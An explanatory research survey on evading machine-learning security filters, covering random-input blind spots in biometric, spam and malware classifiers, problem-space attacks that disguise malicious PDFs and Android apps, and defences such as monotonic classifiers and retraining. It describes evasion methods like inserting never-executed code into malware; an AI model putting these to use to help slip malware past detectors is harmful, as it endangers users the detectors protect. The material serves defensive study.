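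In the biometric systems that Zhao and colleagues rebuilt, the success of random inputs varied widely, even among classifiers of the same type. Linear SVMs accepted on average 49 per cent of random inputs for touchscreen swipes, 24 per cent for gait, 15 per cent for faces and 8 per cent for voices, so we cannot safely assume that a linear classifier accepts most of the input space. In nine of the 16 combinations of classifier and data, the average acceptance rate exceeded the system's ordinary error rate.

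Some accounts were much more vulnerable than the average suggests. The random forests for voice recognition accepted only 1 per cent of random inputs on average, but the forest trained for one user accepted nearly all of them.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the attack works when the attacker can't submit features directly. They generated 100,000 images of random coloured pixels and ran them through the face system's feature extraction. The four types of classifier accepted between 2 and 12 per cent of these images. For randomly generated swipes, the range was 18 to 45 per cent. The random images' features fell in a tiny region of the feature space, which overlapped with the range of only one user's real data. This region is a blind spot because the classifiers had no examples there to learn from.

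Later work on biometrics adopted random inputs as a standard test. *iCTGAN* (2022) applies the random-input attack to systems that recognise people by their gait from phone or watch readings, and also measures the size of the accepted region. *GANTouch* (2022) tests each of its touchscreen models with 10,000 random feature vectors. These studies support the finding that classifiers can accept inputs unlike any legitimate data, but they don't test whether anchor points or a surrogate improve on random search.

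## Does every accepted input count as a successful attack?

An accepted input is a successful attack only if it also serves the attacker's purpose, which the effective attack rate doesn't measure. Sethi and Kantardzic didn't test whether the accepted inputs would have been useful to a spammer or an intruder. Some may describe something harmless, such as an email that advertises nothing, and others may describe something that couldn't exist. This is the main objection to treating their high success rates as evidence of danger.

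An indiscriminate attacker needs an input in both the accepted region and the useful set. Suppose x1 measures part of the payload, the component of an input that does the harm, and the payload works only if x1 is at least 0.6. Useful inputs then fill 40 per cent of the square. The two-feature classifier rejects any input whose features add up to more than 1.2, so it accepts some useful inputs, such as (0.9, 0.1), and rejects others, such as (0.9, 0.8). If the payload also works only when x2 is at least 0.65, the features of every useful input add up to at least 1.25, so the classifier rejects them all and no attack exists.

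| What the payload needs | Useful share of the square | Accepted share | Accepted and useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 100% | 68% | 68% |
| x1 of at least 0.6 | 40% | 68% | 16% |
| x1 of at least 0.6 and x2 of at least 0.65 | 14% | 68% | 0% |

A batch of attack inputs spread evenly over the accepted region has an effective attack rate of 100 per cent in all three cases. But if the payload works only if x1 is at least 0.6, just 24 per cent of that batch is useful, and if it works only when both features are high, none of the batch is useful.

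However, attackers usually know what their payload needs. Someone who sends random probes with x1 of at least 0.6 gets 40 per cent of them accepted, and every accepted probe is useful. These accepted probes are all in blind spots, because no legitimate training example has an x1 above 0.3. The same attacker could use Anchor Points and keep only the anchor points that meet the requirement. Any mixture of those points would also meet it, unless the added noise moved it out of range. The simulated attackers in the Louisville experiments did not know which inputs would be useful and searched the whole space. Even if most of their accepted inputs were useless, a better-informed attacker might still have succeeded.

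*Phantomware* (2026), a paper on detecting new malware campaigns, formalizes the case in which no attack exists. If a detector catches every variant that keeps a given piece of malware's original function, no algorithm can find one that evades it. An indiscriminate attacker could still switch to different malware. To stop that attacker completely, the detector would have to catch every working variant of every piece of malware that would serve the attacker's purpose.

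### Points that match no real object

Sethi and Kantardzic converted categories into yes-or-no features, and their attacks added random noise to these. Suppose a credit application has three features for housing: renting, owning and living rent-free. In a real application, exactly one of them is 1 and the others are 0. The noise might produce 0.4, 0.7 and 0.2, which can't describe a real applicant. The published algorithms have no step that turns these numbers back into a category.

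Word frequencies, which Spambase uses, can also be impossible in combination. Suppose a filter uses the frequencies of 50 different words, each ranging from 0 to 10 per cent of the words in an email. Random values average 5 per cent, so at a typical random point those 50 words make up about 250 per cent of the email.

Other features are linked by simple arithmetic. A bot can choose how far the mouse moves and how long the movement takes, but those two choices fix the average speed. Biggio and colleagues had already warned that features can be linked like this, and that most earlier work on evasion let the attacker change every feature at will.

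Impossible points matter less if the attacker can submit features directly, as Sethi and Kantardzic did with Google's prediction service. A working spam filter calculates the features itself, so a spammer has to write an email that produces them.

Research on other attacks suggests that ignoring such constraints can greatly inflate success rates. *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks* (2025) checked attack inputs for network-traffic classifiers against the rules that real traffic has to follow. Counting only valid inputs reduced the classifiers' measured vulnerability by between 52 and nearly 100 per cent for most attacks. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning via a Systematic Literature Review* (2025) reviewed 53 studies of attacks on data arranged in rows and columns, like the Louisville data. Only 33 of them considered which features an attacker can change. The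 review also cites work in which up to 99 per cent of generated samples violated feasibility constraints.

These figures don't apply directly to Anchor Points or Reverse Engineering. But both attacks change every feature independently and move far from real examples, so there is little reason to expect them to produce fewer impossible inputs.

### Harm in the sender or in the content

In some attacks, the harm comes from who sends the input. Some websites analyze mouse movements to keep bots out. A movement is harmless by itself, but if the website accepts one from a bot, the bot gets in. The useful set therefore contains every movement that the bot can produce, whether or not it looks human. The same is true of the biometric systems that Zhao and colleagues rebuilt, where an impostor succeeds with any swipe or image that the system accepts.

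Malware does harm through its content, so a file that gets past the scanner but no longer runs its malicious code is useless to the attacker. Similarly, a spam email has to keep its advertisement or link, and a network intrusion has to exploit a weakness in the computer it reaches.

The credit-card fraud that Zhou and colleagues describe falls somewhere in between. Any purchase with a stolen card is fraudulent, but a smaller one earns the thief less, so the thief has to decide how small a profit is still worth having.

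In the Louisville results, an accepted input on CAPTCHA is close to a successful attack, provided that a bot can produce the movement. On Spambase and KDD99, where the harm lies in the content, an accepted input may not be a successful attack at all. The seven general benchmarks have no useful set to test against.

### From features back to objects

Whether an input is useful to the attacker depends on the real object, but the classifier receives only the object's features. For example, a spam filter that only counts words can't distinguish a persuasive advertisement from gibberish that contains the same words the same number of times. A point in the feature space should therefore count as useful if the attacker can make at least one useful object with those features.

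In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) formalize what it takes to make such an object. They write φ(z) for the features of an object z. For software, φ has no inverse, because several programs can share the same features and some combinations of features match no program. An attacker who has found a point in the feature space with the features they want must still find a program that produces it, which Pierazzi and colleagues call the inverse feature-mapping problem.

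They list four kinds of constraint that an attack on real objects has to meet:

- **Available transformations:** the attacker can make only certain changes, such as adding code to a program but not removing it.
- **Preserved semantics:** the altered object still does what the original did, as judged by a set of tests.
- **Plausibility:** the object looks genuine to a person who inspects it.
- **Robustness to preprocessing:** the changes survive any cleaning that happens before classification, such as the removal of unused code.

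Researchers still use this list. *REPLICANT* (2026), for example, adopts all four constraints for attacks on Android malware detectors.

An indiscriminate attacker can relax some of these constraints. The attacker doesn't have to preserve the behaviour of a particular original, so any behaviour that serves the attacker will do. Plausibility matters only if someone looks at the input, and nobody normally inspects individual mouse movements. But the attacker must still be able to build the object, and it must work after preprocessing.

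Making one change to a real object often forces others. A piece of code copied into an app may need supporting code, which has features of its own. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features. If x is the original's feature vector, δ the change the attacker wants and η the side effects, the altered object has the features

x + δ + η.

In the two-feature example, an attacker who starts at (0.9, 0.8) might want to lower x2 by 0.55 to reach (0.9, 0.25), which the classifier accepts. But if the only edit that lowers x2 by this much also raises x1 by 0.1, the real object ends up at (1, 0.25), which the classifier rejects. Such side effects can also help the attacker. For software, it is generally impossible to calculate them exactly in advance.

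Pierazzi and colleagues prove that an attack on real objects requires an attack in the feature space that respects the limits real objects impose on features. They also prove that such a feature-space attack is enough if the attacker can turn every permitted change of features into a valid change of the object. This condition roughly holds for digital images, where an attacker can set each pixel separately, but rarely for software.

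The Louisville experiments don't quite establish even the necessary condition, because all the attacker knew about valid inputs was the type and range of each feature. Interpolating between anchor points could also produce invalid inputs. Pierazzi and colleagues show a case where the feasible inputs form two separate areas, so a mixture of two real inputs could fall in the gap between them. For example, if a feature records whether a file contains a script, a value halfway between yes and no doesn't correspond to any file.

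### Malware that still works

Two groups have shown that an attacker can get past a detector and keep the payload. In *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, Xu, Qi and Evans (2016) attacked PDFrate and Hidost, two detectors of malicious PDF files. They started with 500 malicious files that both detectors caught and tried to make a working variant of each that the detector under attack would accept.

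Their program repeatedly inserted, deleted or replaced parts of a file, taking new material from three harmless PDFs. It sent each variant to the detector and also opened it in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with a PDF reader installed. The sandbox recorded which web addresses the file requested and which computers it tried to contact. If a variant no longer behaved like the original, the program replaced it with the original or an earlier, better variant. It started the next round from the working variants with the best detector scores.

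The program found a working variant of each of the 500 files against both detectors. On one desktop computer, this took just under six days for PDFrate and about two for Hidost, mostly spent running files in the sandbox. Against PDFrate, the program produced 16,985 successful variants. Inserting a single page was enough for 155 of the 500 files, while some others needed hundreds of changes.

Xu and colleagues also tried a simpler check, which looked for the malicious code without confirming that it ran. This check passed many variants that wouldn't have worked, because the edits often stopped the code from running. The effective attack rate involves no check at all, so it could count such variants as successes too. The sandbox test also had limits. It covered only network activity, and when the researchers ran each unaltered file ten times, the behaviour matched the file's usual pattern in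 95 per cent of runs on average.

In this attack, the program had access to the detector's numerical score, which most outside attackers don't. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that hiding the scores might make their method infeasible. But *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (2017) reports that another method, which computes its own measure of progress without the detector's scores, also evaded both detectors every time on the paper's evaluation data.

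Pierazzi and colleagues tested their attack on about 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018, of which 17,625 were malware. The target was DREBIN, a linear classifier whose features record whether an app contains particular permissions, web addresses and other components. The attacker, who knew everything about the classifier, took pieces of code from harmless apps, chose those that would lower the malware's score, and inserted them into the malware behind a condition that was always false. The inserted code never ran, so the malicious behaviour stayed the same, but the classifier still counted the inserted code's features. The researchers designed the condition so that code-analysis software would have difficulty detecting that it was always false.

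This attack succeeded on every malicious app that DREBIN had caught, except those on which the code-insertion software crashed. Pierazzi and colleagues excluded the crashes from the success rate because they considered them faults in a research prototype. They confirmed that the altered apps installed and started, but only inferred from the attack's design that the malicious behaviour survived. A sandbox record of that behaviour would be stronger evidence.

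*DroidBreaker* (2026) raises this problem about Android attacks generally. None of the earlier work it reviews used tests that could reliably confirm that the altered apps still behaved as before, and it concludes that such work systematically overestimates success rates. So the doubt about the Louisville figures also applies to some research on real programs.

Each of these attacks tries to preserve the behaviour of a particular piece of malware, but neither group limited how far the features could change. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, any file with the same network behaviour as the original counted as useful, and an indiscriminate attacker would find many other files useful too. The experiments therefore show that these detectors accepted some useful inputs. They don't show that someone probing at random could have found those inputs, or that the inputs were in blind spots. The altered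 Android apps mostly had sizes and other statistics within the normal range for harmless apps.

### Does a large change ruin an input?

For their restrained attack, Zhou and colleagues assume that large changes tend to make a malicious input less useful. They call this an intuition and didn't measure it. If it were generally true, most blind spots far from known attacks would be useless to an attacker, and targeted evaluations that limit distance would miss few useful attacks.

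The two-feature example shows how the idea can fail. Suppose again that the payload works only if x1 is at least 0.6, and that the attacker starts at (0.9, 0.8). Lowering x1 to 0.4 or x2 to 0.3 changes the input by the same amount and gets it accepted, but only the change to x1 destroys the payload. The attacker can even lower x2 to 0, a bigger change, and the payload will still work.

Xu and colleagues describe a real case of this, a malicious PDF that PDFrate scored at 0.998, where 1 is the most malicious. After their program inserted pages from a harmless document, the file had 70 fonts instead of 0 and 68 pages instead of 1, and its size had grown about fourteenfold. The score fell to 0.43, below the threshold of 0.5, and the malicious behaviour didn't change. Few of the malicious files in the training data had contained any fonts, because their makers hadn't bothered to add text. The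 detector had therefore learned to treat missing fonts as a warning sign, although the attack code works with or without them.

The Android results support the same conclusion. Pierazzi and colleagues also attacked Sec-SVM, a hardened version of DREBIN that spreads its weights more evenly so that an attacker has to alter more features. The attack did alter more features, but it still succeeded on every app that the insertion software could process, and the finished apps had similar statistics to those made to evade ordinary DREBIN. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that counting changed features overestimated Sec-SVM's protection.

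*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) makes a broader version of this argument. Research on images usually assumes that an attack is a small change, but this doesn't hold for malware. Parts of the feature space are also out of reach however much an attacker alters a program. A distance limit can therefore exclude points the attacker could use and include others that no program can reach.

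Some evidence supports Zhou and colleagues' view that large changes often reduce an input's usefulness. In the study of network traffic, the C&W attack, which looks for very small changes, produced the lowest share of invalid inputs. An input close to a real one is more likely to be possible, especially when nobody has checked the rules that connect its features. For the thief with a stolen card, a larger cut in the amount also means less profit. But measuring the size of a change can't replace testing whether the input still works.

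Such a test also has to suit the kind of input. Biggio and colleagues assumed that attackers can't remove content from a malicious PDF, but most of Xu and colleagues' successful variants against Hidost involved deletions. One deleted an entry belonging to the file's script that the PDF reader didn't need to run the script. By contrast, *Tarallo* (2025) attacks detectors that watch the requests a program makes to the operating system while it runs. The attacker can only add requests, because deleting or changing existing ones would break the program.

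### Counting only useful inputs

A better success rate would be the share of submitted inputs that are both accepted and useful. *CaFA* (2025), an attack on neural networks that classify tabular data, uses a measure close to this. It learns rules from examples of real data and counts an attack as feasible and successful only if the input fools the network and obeys the rules. This measure would exclude the applicant with three partial kinds of housing. It wouldn't exclude an ordinary email that advertises nothing, because rules learned from data show whether an input is possible, not whether it is useful to an attacker.

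Attackers can often test whether an input is useful without probing the classifier. A malware author can run a file on their own computer before submitting it to the detector, and a spammer can read the email. This testing takes time, and it was the slowest part of Xu and colleagues' experiment. Images meant to deceive people may need to be tested on human judges.

Evaluations that require working malware can also miss part of the indiscriminate attacker's success, because they start with malware that the detector catches. Xu and colleagues chose their 500 files from 1,384 malicious PDFs that still worked after their software had taken them apart and reassembled them. Hidost caught only 502 of these, and the researchers set aside the other 882 because those files needed no further disguise. Pierazzi and colleagues had 5,952 malicious test apps and likewise excluded the 622 that DREBIN already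 accepted and the 1,844 that Sec-SVM already accepted. The excluded samples came from collections of known malware, so other defences might have recognised them. But an attacker who only had to get past the classifier, and didn't care which malware did so, could have sent any of them without a search.

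## Which defences shrink blind spots, and what do they cost?

A defender can remove blind spots, make them harder to find, or shorten the time an attacker has to use them. The most direct way to remove them is to accept only inputs that fall where legitimate data are dense.

### Enclosing the legitimate class

In their paper on evasion, Biggio and colleagues suggest penalising a classifier during training for accepting inputs where p(x) is low. Its boundary would then fit more tightly around the legitimate data, and attackers would have to imitate legitimate inputs. That isn't always possible, since a malicious PDF still has to contain a working exploit.

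They left the form of the penalty open and didn't test the idea. A simple version would scatter artificial points over the feature space, discard those close to legitimate examples, and train the classifier to reject the rest. A thousand points cover the space well when there are two features, but with 57 features they would be so far apart that many blind spots could remain between them.

Biggio and colleagues expect enclosure to increase false positives. Suppose a filter accepts an input only if every feature lies within the range that covers 99 per cent of its legitimate values. If the features vary independently, the filter rejects about 10 per cent of legitimate inputs with ten features and 44 per cent with 57. Widening the ranges reduces these rejections but enlarges the accepted region. With ten features, widening each range from 30 to 40 per cent of the feature's full range makes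 the region 18 times larger, and the chance that at least one of 1,000 random probes lands in it rises from 0.6 to 10 per cent.

One-class models, which learn only from legitimate examples, can also be less accurate. Zhou and colleagues compared a one-class SVM with an ordinary one on Spambase and on a collection of spam web pages. Without an attack, the one-class SVM's accuracy was 69.5 per cent on Spambase and 68.5 per cent on the web pages, against 88.1 and 87.4 per cent for the ordinary SVM. It was also less accurate at every attack strength they tried. But their simulated attacks moved spam towards real legitimate examples, into the region that a one-class model accepts. Against Anchor Points, which doesn't aim for legitimate data, the Louisville group's one-class model was much more effective on ten artificial features, though it barely helped on CAPTCHA.

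An attacker facing a tight boundary can imitate a legitimate input. In Biggio and colleagues' PDF experiments, an attack that favoured resemblance to legitimate files evaded some RBF SVMs significantly more often than one that only lowered the classifier's score. An indiscriminate attacker can also choose to imitate a legitimate input that is compatible with the payload.

### Referring doubtful inputs to a person

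A classifier can abstain, referring an input to someone else, such as a human analyst, instead of accepting or rejecting it. *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (Incer, Theodorides and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier work in which referring a small number of files raised a malware detector's detection rate from 72 to 89 per cent.

Abstention helps with blind spots only if the classifier refers the inputs in them to an analyst. Many systems refer inputs close to the decision boundary, but blind spots can be far from it. If the two-feature classifier refers every input whose features add up to between 1 and 1.4, it still accepts half the square, including (0.9, 0.05). Referring everything far from the legitimate data would catch that point, but the analyst would also have to check every unusual legitimate input.

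Attackers can adapt to a review threshold. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, tested Android malware detectors that sent the 400 apps they were least sure about each month to a simulated analyst for labelling. In one test, the attacker kept adding harmless code to malware until the detector accepted it with enough confidence not to send it for review. This worked on all the malware that DREBIN, one of the detectors, had previously caught. An attacker could also overload the analyst, who would need five months to check a batch of 2,000 inputs at 400 a month.

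### Training for low confidence far from the data

Abstention would work better if classifiers were reliably unsure about strange inputs. Hein and colleagues, who proved that ReLU networks can become more confident with distance, also proposed a training method to counteract this. It adds a second term to the usual average loss:

average loss on training data + λ · average over noise images z of [largest log-confidence at any u close to z].

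An algorithm searches near each noise image for the version that makes the network most confident in any class, and training then reduces that confidence. λ sets the weight of this goal relative to accuracy. Hein and colleagues report that the method greatly reduced confidence far from the training data without substantially increasing the error on ordinary images.

Their theorem still applies to a ReLU network trained this way. Even among valid images, the training covers only the kinds of noise the defender chose, so an attacker can look for strange inputs of another kind.

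A certificate is stronger than a test because it proves an upper limit on confidence for every input in a stated region. The earlier results for RBF networks and for networks with an extra class are certificates of this kind.

Low confidence also has to affect the decision. The small kernel model without the constant b accepts half the square if it picks the more likely class. If it accepts only inputs it classifies as legitimate with more than 55 per cent confidence, it accepts at most 26 per cent of the square, while still accepting all the legitimate training data. A higher threshold would remove more blind spots, but raising it far enough would make the filter reject or refer legitimate inputs too. Attackers can respond by searching closer to the legitimate data, where confidence is still high.

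### Training against simulated attacks

Zhou and colleagues took a different approach and trained SVMs to withstand their free-range and restrained attacks. An ordinary linear SVM minimises

½‖w‖² + C · Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)),

where yᵢ is +1 for malicious examples and −1 for legitimate ones. The sum penalises examples on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it, and C sets the weight of that penalty. Zhou and colleagues replace each malicious xᵢ with xᵢ + δᵢ, where δᵢ is whichever permitted movement increases the penalty most. For a linear classifier, this worst case moves every feature as far as allowed in the direction that lowers the score. They turn the whole problem into a single convex optimisation, which standard software can solve.

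In the two-feature example, an ordinary SVM puts the boundary midway between the classes, at x1 + x2 = 1, and accepts half the square. Training against a free-range attack with C_f = 0.5 allows for malicious examples whose features add up to as little as 0.7. This moves the boundary to x1 + x2 = 0.65, so the classifier accepts only 21 per cent of the square. Once C_f exceeds about 0.57, the moved malicious examples overlap with the legitimate ones, and no linear classifier can separate them.

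Zhou and colleagues tested the classifiers by moving each malicious test example part of the way towards a randomly chosen legitimate one. The table gives accuracy in per cent without an attack and after moves of 50 and 70 per cent of the way. The restrained SVM uses a middle setting (C_δ = 0.5 on Spambase and C_ξ = 0.5 on web spam).

| Classifier | Spambase, no attack | 50% | 70% | Web spam, no attack | 50% | 70% |
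|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SVM | 88.1 | 74.2 | 68.0 | 87.4 | 64.4 | 53.4 |
| Free-range, C_f = 0.1 | 88.2 | 81.7 | 75.7 | 81.4 | 72.7 | 59.1 |
| Free-range, C_f = 0.5 | 87.0 | 83.6 | 80.4 | 68.4 | 61.7 | 65.8 |
| Free-range, C_f = 0.9 | 82.4 | 81.5 | 80.2 | 60.6 | 60.6 | 60.6 |
| Restrained | 87.4 | 84.9 | 80.4 | 85.5 | 77.2 | 64.1 |

On Spambase, preparing for attacks reduced accuracy only slightly when there was no attack, and helped considerably when there was one. On web spam, where the classes are harder to separate, preparing for the strongest free-range attack reduced accuracy without an attack from 87.4 to 60.6 per cent. Accuracy stayed at 60.6 per cent however far the spam moved, as it would if the classifier labelled every page as spam. Such a classifier would have no blind spots, but it would also block every legitimate page. The same setting gave 50 per cent accuracy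 on artificial data that an ordinary SVM classified perfectly.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the restrained model performs more consistently, and they advise keeping C_f at 0.3 or below if the defender uses the free-range model. All their test attacks moved towards legitimate data, so the results don't show how many blind spots the training removed elsewhere. In the two-feature example, even the hardened classifier accepts the point (0.6, 0.02), which an attacker could find by random probing.

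### Monotonic classifiers

A monotonic classifier can prevent attackers from evading detection by adding content to a file. Its malware score f never falls when a feature increases, so f(x) ≤ f(x′) if no feature is lower in x′ than in x. This protection holds if every feature records whether the file contains something, because adding content then can't lower any feature.

This is useful when attackers can easily change features in one direction but not the other. Incer and colleagues examined the features of an existing detector for Windows programs. They kept imported functions and file operations, because an attacker can easily add these but may break the malware by removing them. Digital signatures work the other way round, since anyone can strip a signature from a program but can't easily get malware signed by a trusted company. The researchers therefore set each signature feature to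 1 when the signature was missing. They dropped features that attackers can change at will, such as the internet addresses a program contacts, which left about 100,000 of the original 200,000 features.

Incer and colleagues trained classifiers at five dates on 500,000 earlier scans and tested each on the next 40,000. At a false-positive rate of about 1 per cent, the monotonic classifier detected 61.9 per cent of malware on average, compared with 74.6 per cent for an ordinary classifier with all the features. They call the difference the cost of security. They didn't test an ordinary classifier on the reduced feature set, so part of the difference may come from dropping features rather than from monotonicity.

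The guarantee covers only malware that the classifier already detects. The defence could make things easier for an attacker who doesn't care which malware gets through, because the monotonic classifier misses 38 per cent of malware, compared with 25 per cent for the ordinary one.

Incer and colleagues recovered most of the loss in detection by flagging a file if either a monotonic or an ordinary classifier flagged it. One such combination detected 73 per cent of malware at a false-positive rate of about 1 per cent. The monotonic classifier alone detected 56 per cent, and attackers can't disguise those files by adding content, though they may still be able to disguise the other 17 per cent.

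Herzog and colleagues trained Android malware detectors on apps from 2021 and tested them on apps from July 2022 to December 2024. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Making a detector monotonic reduced its F1 score by 23 per cent for a linear model, 37 per cent for boosted trees and 65 per cent for a neural network. The score falls because a monotonic detector can't treat any feature as evidence that an app is legitimate. If a legitimate app has every feature of a malicious one plus others, it scores at least as high, so the detector can't flag the malicious app without also flagging the legitimate one.

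Their own design, MalSets, loses 20 per cent. It turns each feature s of an app into a list of numbers φ₁(s), φ₂(s) and so on, then keeps the largest value in each position:

r_j = the maximum of φ_j(s) over all features s in the app.

The final score is a constant plus a sum of the r_j with non-negative weights. Adding a feature can raise a maximum but never lower it, so the score can't fall. MalSets also reads features that were absent from the training data, while the other detectors ignore them. MalSets reached an F1 score of 38.4, compared with 48.1 for a version without the monotonic constraint and 23.9 for the best earlier monotonic detector. None of five attacks, including one with full knowledge of the detector, evaded any of the fully monotonic detectors by adding up to 100 pieces of harmless code.

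Microsoft describes adding clean features to malware as a routine tactic, and points out that a monotonic model forces attackers to remove malicious features instead. Herzog and colleagues did not test such removals, which they call an open problem. For PDF files, *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) found that monotonic classifiers had the best proven resistance to insertions, but that classifiers trained against both insertions and deletions did better when the attacker could make any change.

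The choice of features also matters. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* points out that an attacker may find it hard to remove readable text from a file, but can easily lower a feature that measures the proportion of a particular byte by adding other bytes. The paper proves that any robust classifier can be rewritten as a monotonic one if its features are processed suitably, and proposes learning this processing together with the classifier.

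A monotonic classifier can still accept a large region of inputs. The two-feature classifier is already monotonic, because raising either feature never turns a rejection into an acceptance, yet it accepts 68 per cent of the square. An attacker who builds inputs from scratch can still find (0.9, 0.1).

### Obstructing the search

Limiting the number of probes leaves every blind spot in place but can stop an attacker from finding one. If a classifier accepts a share p of the space, the chance that at least one of n random probes succeeds is

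1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For the two-feature classifier, two probes give a 90 per cent chance of finding a blind spot, so no practical limit on probes would help. A limit of 1,000 is much more effective if the accepted region is tiny, as with a classifier that sets tight bounds on ten features. Attackers can respond by using more accounts or starting from a legitimate input. Strict limits also inconvenience legitimate users who send many inputs.

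A defender can also store recent inputs and look for accounts whose inputs are suspiciously similar. This works well against attacks like Lowd and Meek's, in which consecutive probes may differ in only one feature. Anchor Points spreads its probes more widely. With d features and a radius of 0.34, a probe typically lands about 0.34·√d from its anchor point, more than three times the blocking distance in the blacklist simulation. A monitor that looks for inputs unlike legitimate traffic would be more likely to detect these probes, but it would also flag some legitimate users with unusual inputs. An attacker can make either kind of monitoring harder by splitting the probes among many accounts.

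Defenders can also keep some features secret. Suppose the two-feature classifier also has a hidden third feature and accepts an input only if that feature is at most 0.3. An attacker whose inputs vary randomly on it would lose 70 per cent of those that would otherwise pass. But the attacker can repeat whatever method produced a successful input without knowing why it passed. In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, Biggio and colleagues advise defenders to make only minimal assumptions about what they can keep secret.

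### Retraining and detecting drift

Retraining limits how long an attacker can use a blind spot. If the defender of the two-feature classifier discovers an attack at (0.95, 0.05), lowering the threshold from 1.2 to 0.8 blocks it and reduces the accepted share of the square from 68 to 32 per cent. The attacker then needs only about three random probes on average to find another accepted point. Biggio and colleagues call this cycle a reactive arms race and recommend simulating likely attacks before deployment so that each round takes the attacker longer.

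Herzog and colleagues tested how much monthly retraining helps when disguised malware can enter the training data. When it could not, their strongest attack succeeded with essentially all the malware that three detectors had caught. When it could, the success rate fell to 55 per cent against DeepDrebin, a neural network, and to 26 per cent against DRMD, a detector based on reinforcement learning, but stayed at 100 per cent against DREBIN. The attacker was disguising particular apps, so an indiscriminate attacker might succeed more often.

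Detectors also need retraining because ordinary software and malware both change. Incer and colleagues' monotonic classifier from March 2013 detected 57 per cent of malware at first but 44 per cent by June 2014, while its false-positive rate rose from 1.0 to 4.6 per cent.

Retraining requires labels, which take time and money to obtain, so defenders want to know when it is necessary. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2017) presents a method for detecting concept drift, which is a change over time in the data or in how they relate to the correct labels. The method monitors the share of inputs that fall in the classifier's region of uncertainty and, without needing labels, signals possible drift when that share changes markedly. A small number of attack inputs deep inside the accepted region might hardly affect that share.

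*Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* deals with drift that an attacker causes deliberately. Its method divides the features between two classifiers, one that makes the decisions and a hidden one that only monitors them. An attacker who probes the system learns how to get past the first classifier, but the second may classify the resulting inputs as malicious, so growing disagreement between the two suggests an attack. This detects the use of a blind spot but doesn't remove it, and the defender still has to obtain labels and retrain. An attacker can try to avoid detection by sending inputs slowly, or by imitating legitimate data on more features than the visible classifier seems to require.

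## Why do most robustness evaluations leave these attacks out?

Most robustness evaluations give the attacker an input and limit how much the attacker can change it, which rules out indiscriminate attacks. In 2017, Sethi and Kantardzic wrote that researchers had "largely ignored" such attacks, and named the free-range attack as the only earlier mention they had found. They based this on their own reading of the literature and didn't count papers.

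Other researchers had at least considered the idea. The Berkeley taxonomy included a category for these attacks in 2006, and in 2014 Nguyen and colleagues searched for images that would fool a neural network, without starting from a photograph. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes another example, Carlini and colleagues' work on hidden voice commands. These are noises that a voice assistant obeys but people can't understand, and the attacker can use any noise that has this effect.

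However, the taxonomy didn't include an attack method, and Nguyen and colleagues weren't trying to get past a filter. Sethi and Kantardzic's claim seems fair for attacks that search a security filter using only its accept-or-reject answers, but it is too strong as a description of the whole field.

### What surveys and benchmarks cover

Gilmer and colleagues surveyed defences against small changes to an input and found the same rules in "well over fifty" papers. The attacker receives an input drawn at random from the data, may change it up to a fixed limit, and wins if the classifier gets the changed input wrong. But they chose papers about defences of this kind, so the figure doesn't show what share of all robustness research follows these rules.

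In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) reviewed 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. They found 88 on attacks against machine learning, 78 of which considered only deep learning. They recorded the type of attack and the kind of data in each paper, but not whether the attacker had a particular input to disguise.

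*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes a public ranking of image classifiers that shows what a standard evaluation covers. One test limits how much any pixel value can change. Another limits the straight-line distance between the original image and the altered one. Researchers call both kinds of change norm-bounded perturbations. A third test uses distortions that can occur without an attacker. All three tests start from existing images.

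The description of evasion in NIST's 2025 taxonomy assumes that the attacker starts with an original sample. These sources show that bounded changes were the norm in research on defences for image classifiers, but none of them measures how rarely researchers study indiscriminate attacks.

### Why evaluators limit the size of a change

If an evaluator changes a photograph of a cat only slightly, it still shows a cat, and nobody has to relabel it. Croce and colleagues limit changes to sizes that other researchers chose so that the label would stay correct. Gilmer and colleagues call this method label propagation, because it applies each input's label to the points around it. They add that the rest of the input space is hard to evaluate automatically.

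Nearly all possible images fall outside the limits that RobustBench sets for attacks. A CIFAR-10 image is a small photograph made up of 3,072 numbers, which we can scale to run from 0 to 1. RobustBench lets each number change by up to 8/255 in either direction, so the permitted versions of one image fill at most (16/255)^3072 of the space of possible images, and those of all 10,000 test images together fill at most about 10^-3690. Most of the remaining space is meaningless static, so this fraction doesn't measure how many useful attacks the test misses. But if an attack finds an image outside these limits, a person may have to decide what it is.

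A fixed limit also makes scores comparable. Croce and colleagues measure

robust accuracy = (test inputs labelled correctly after every permitted change) / (all test inputs).

The top CIFAR-10 entry listed had an ordinary accuracy of 92.23 per cent and a robust accuracy of 66.56 per cent, just ahead of the next entry's robust accuracy of 65.87 per cent. This ranking makes sense only because both classifiers faced the same limit.

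Nobody can try every permitted change to an image, so Croce and colleagues run four attacks in turn, each on the images where the previous ones failed. If all four fail on an image, the classifier gets credit for it. A better attack might have succeeded, so the score is an upper bound on the classifier's true robustness.

Weak attacks have often made defences look better than they were. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) reports that later attacks broke more than 50 defences from leading machine-learning conferences and journals, and that researchers responded by setting up public rankings with fixed attack settings. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) presents AttackBench, which compares attacks to find those that best expose a model's worst errors.

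The wish for reliable scores also affects which defences RobustBench admits. Croce and colleagues exclude classifiers whose answers vary randomly, because standard attacks can't measure their robustness dependably, and they consider reliable measurement more important than accepting every kind of defence. This rule would exclude the randomised ensemble that the Louisville group tested.

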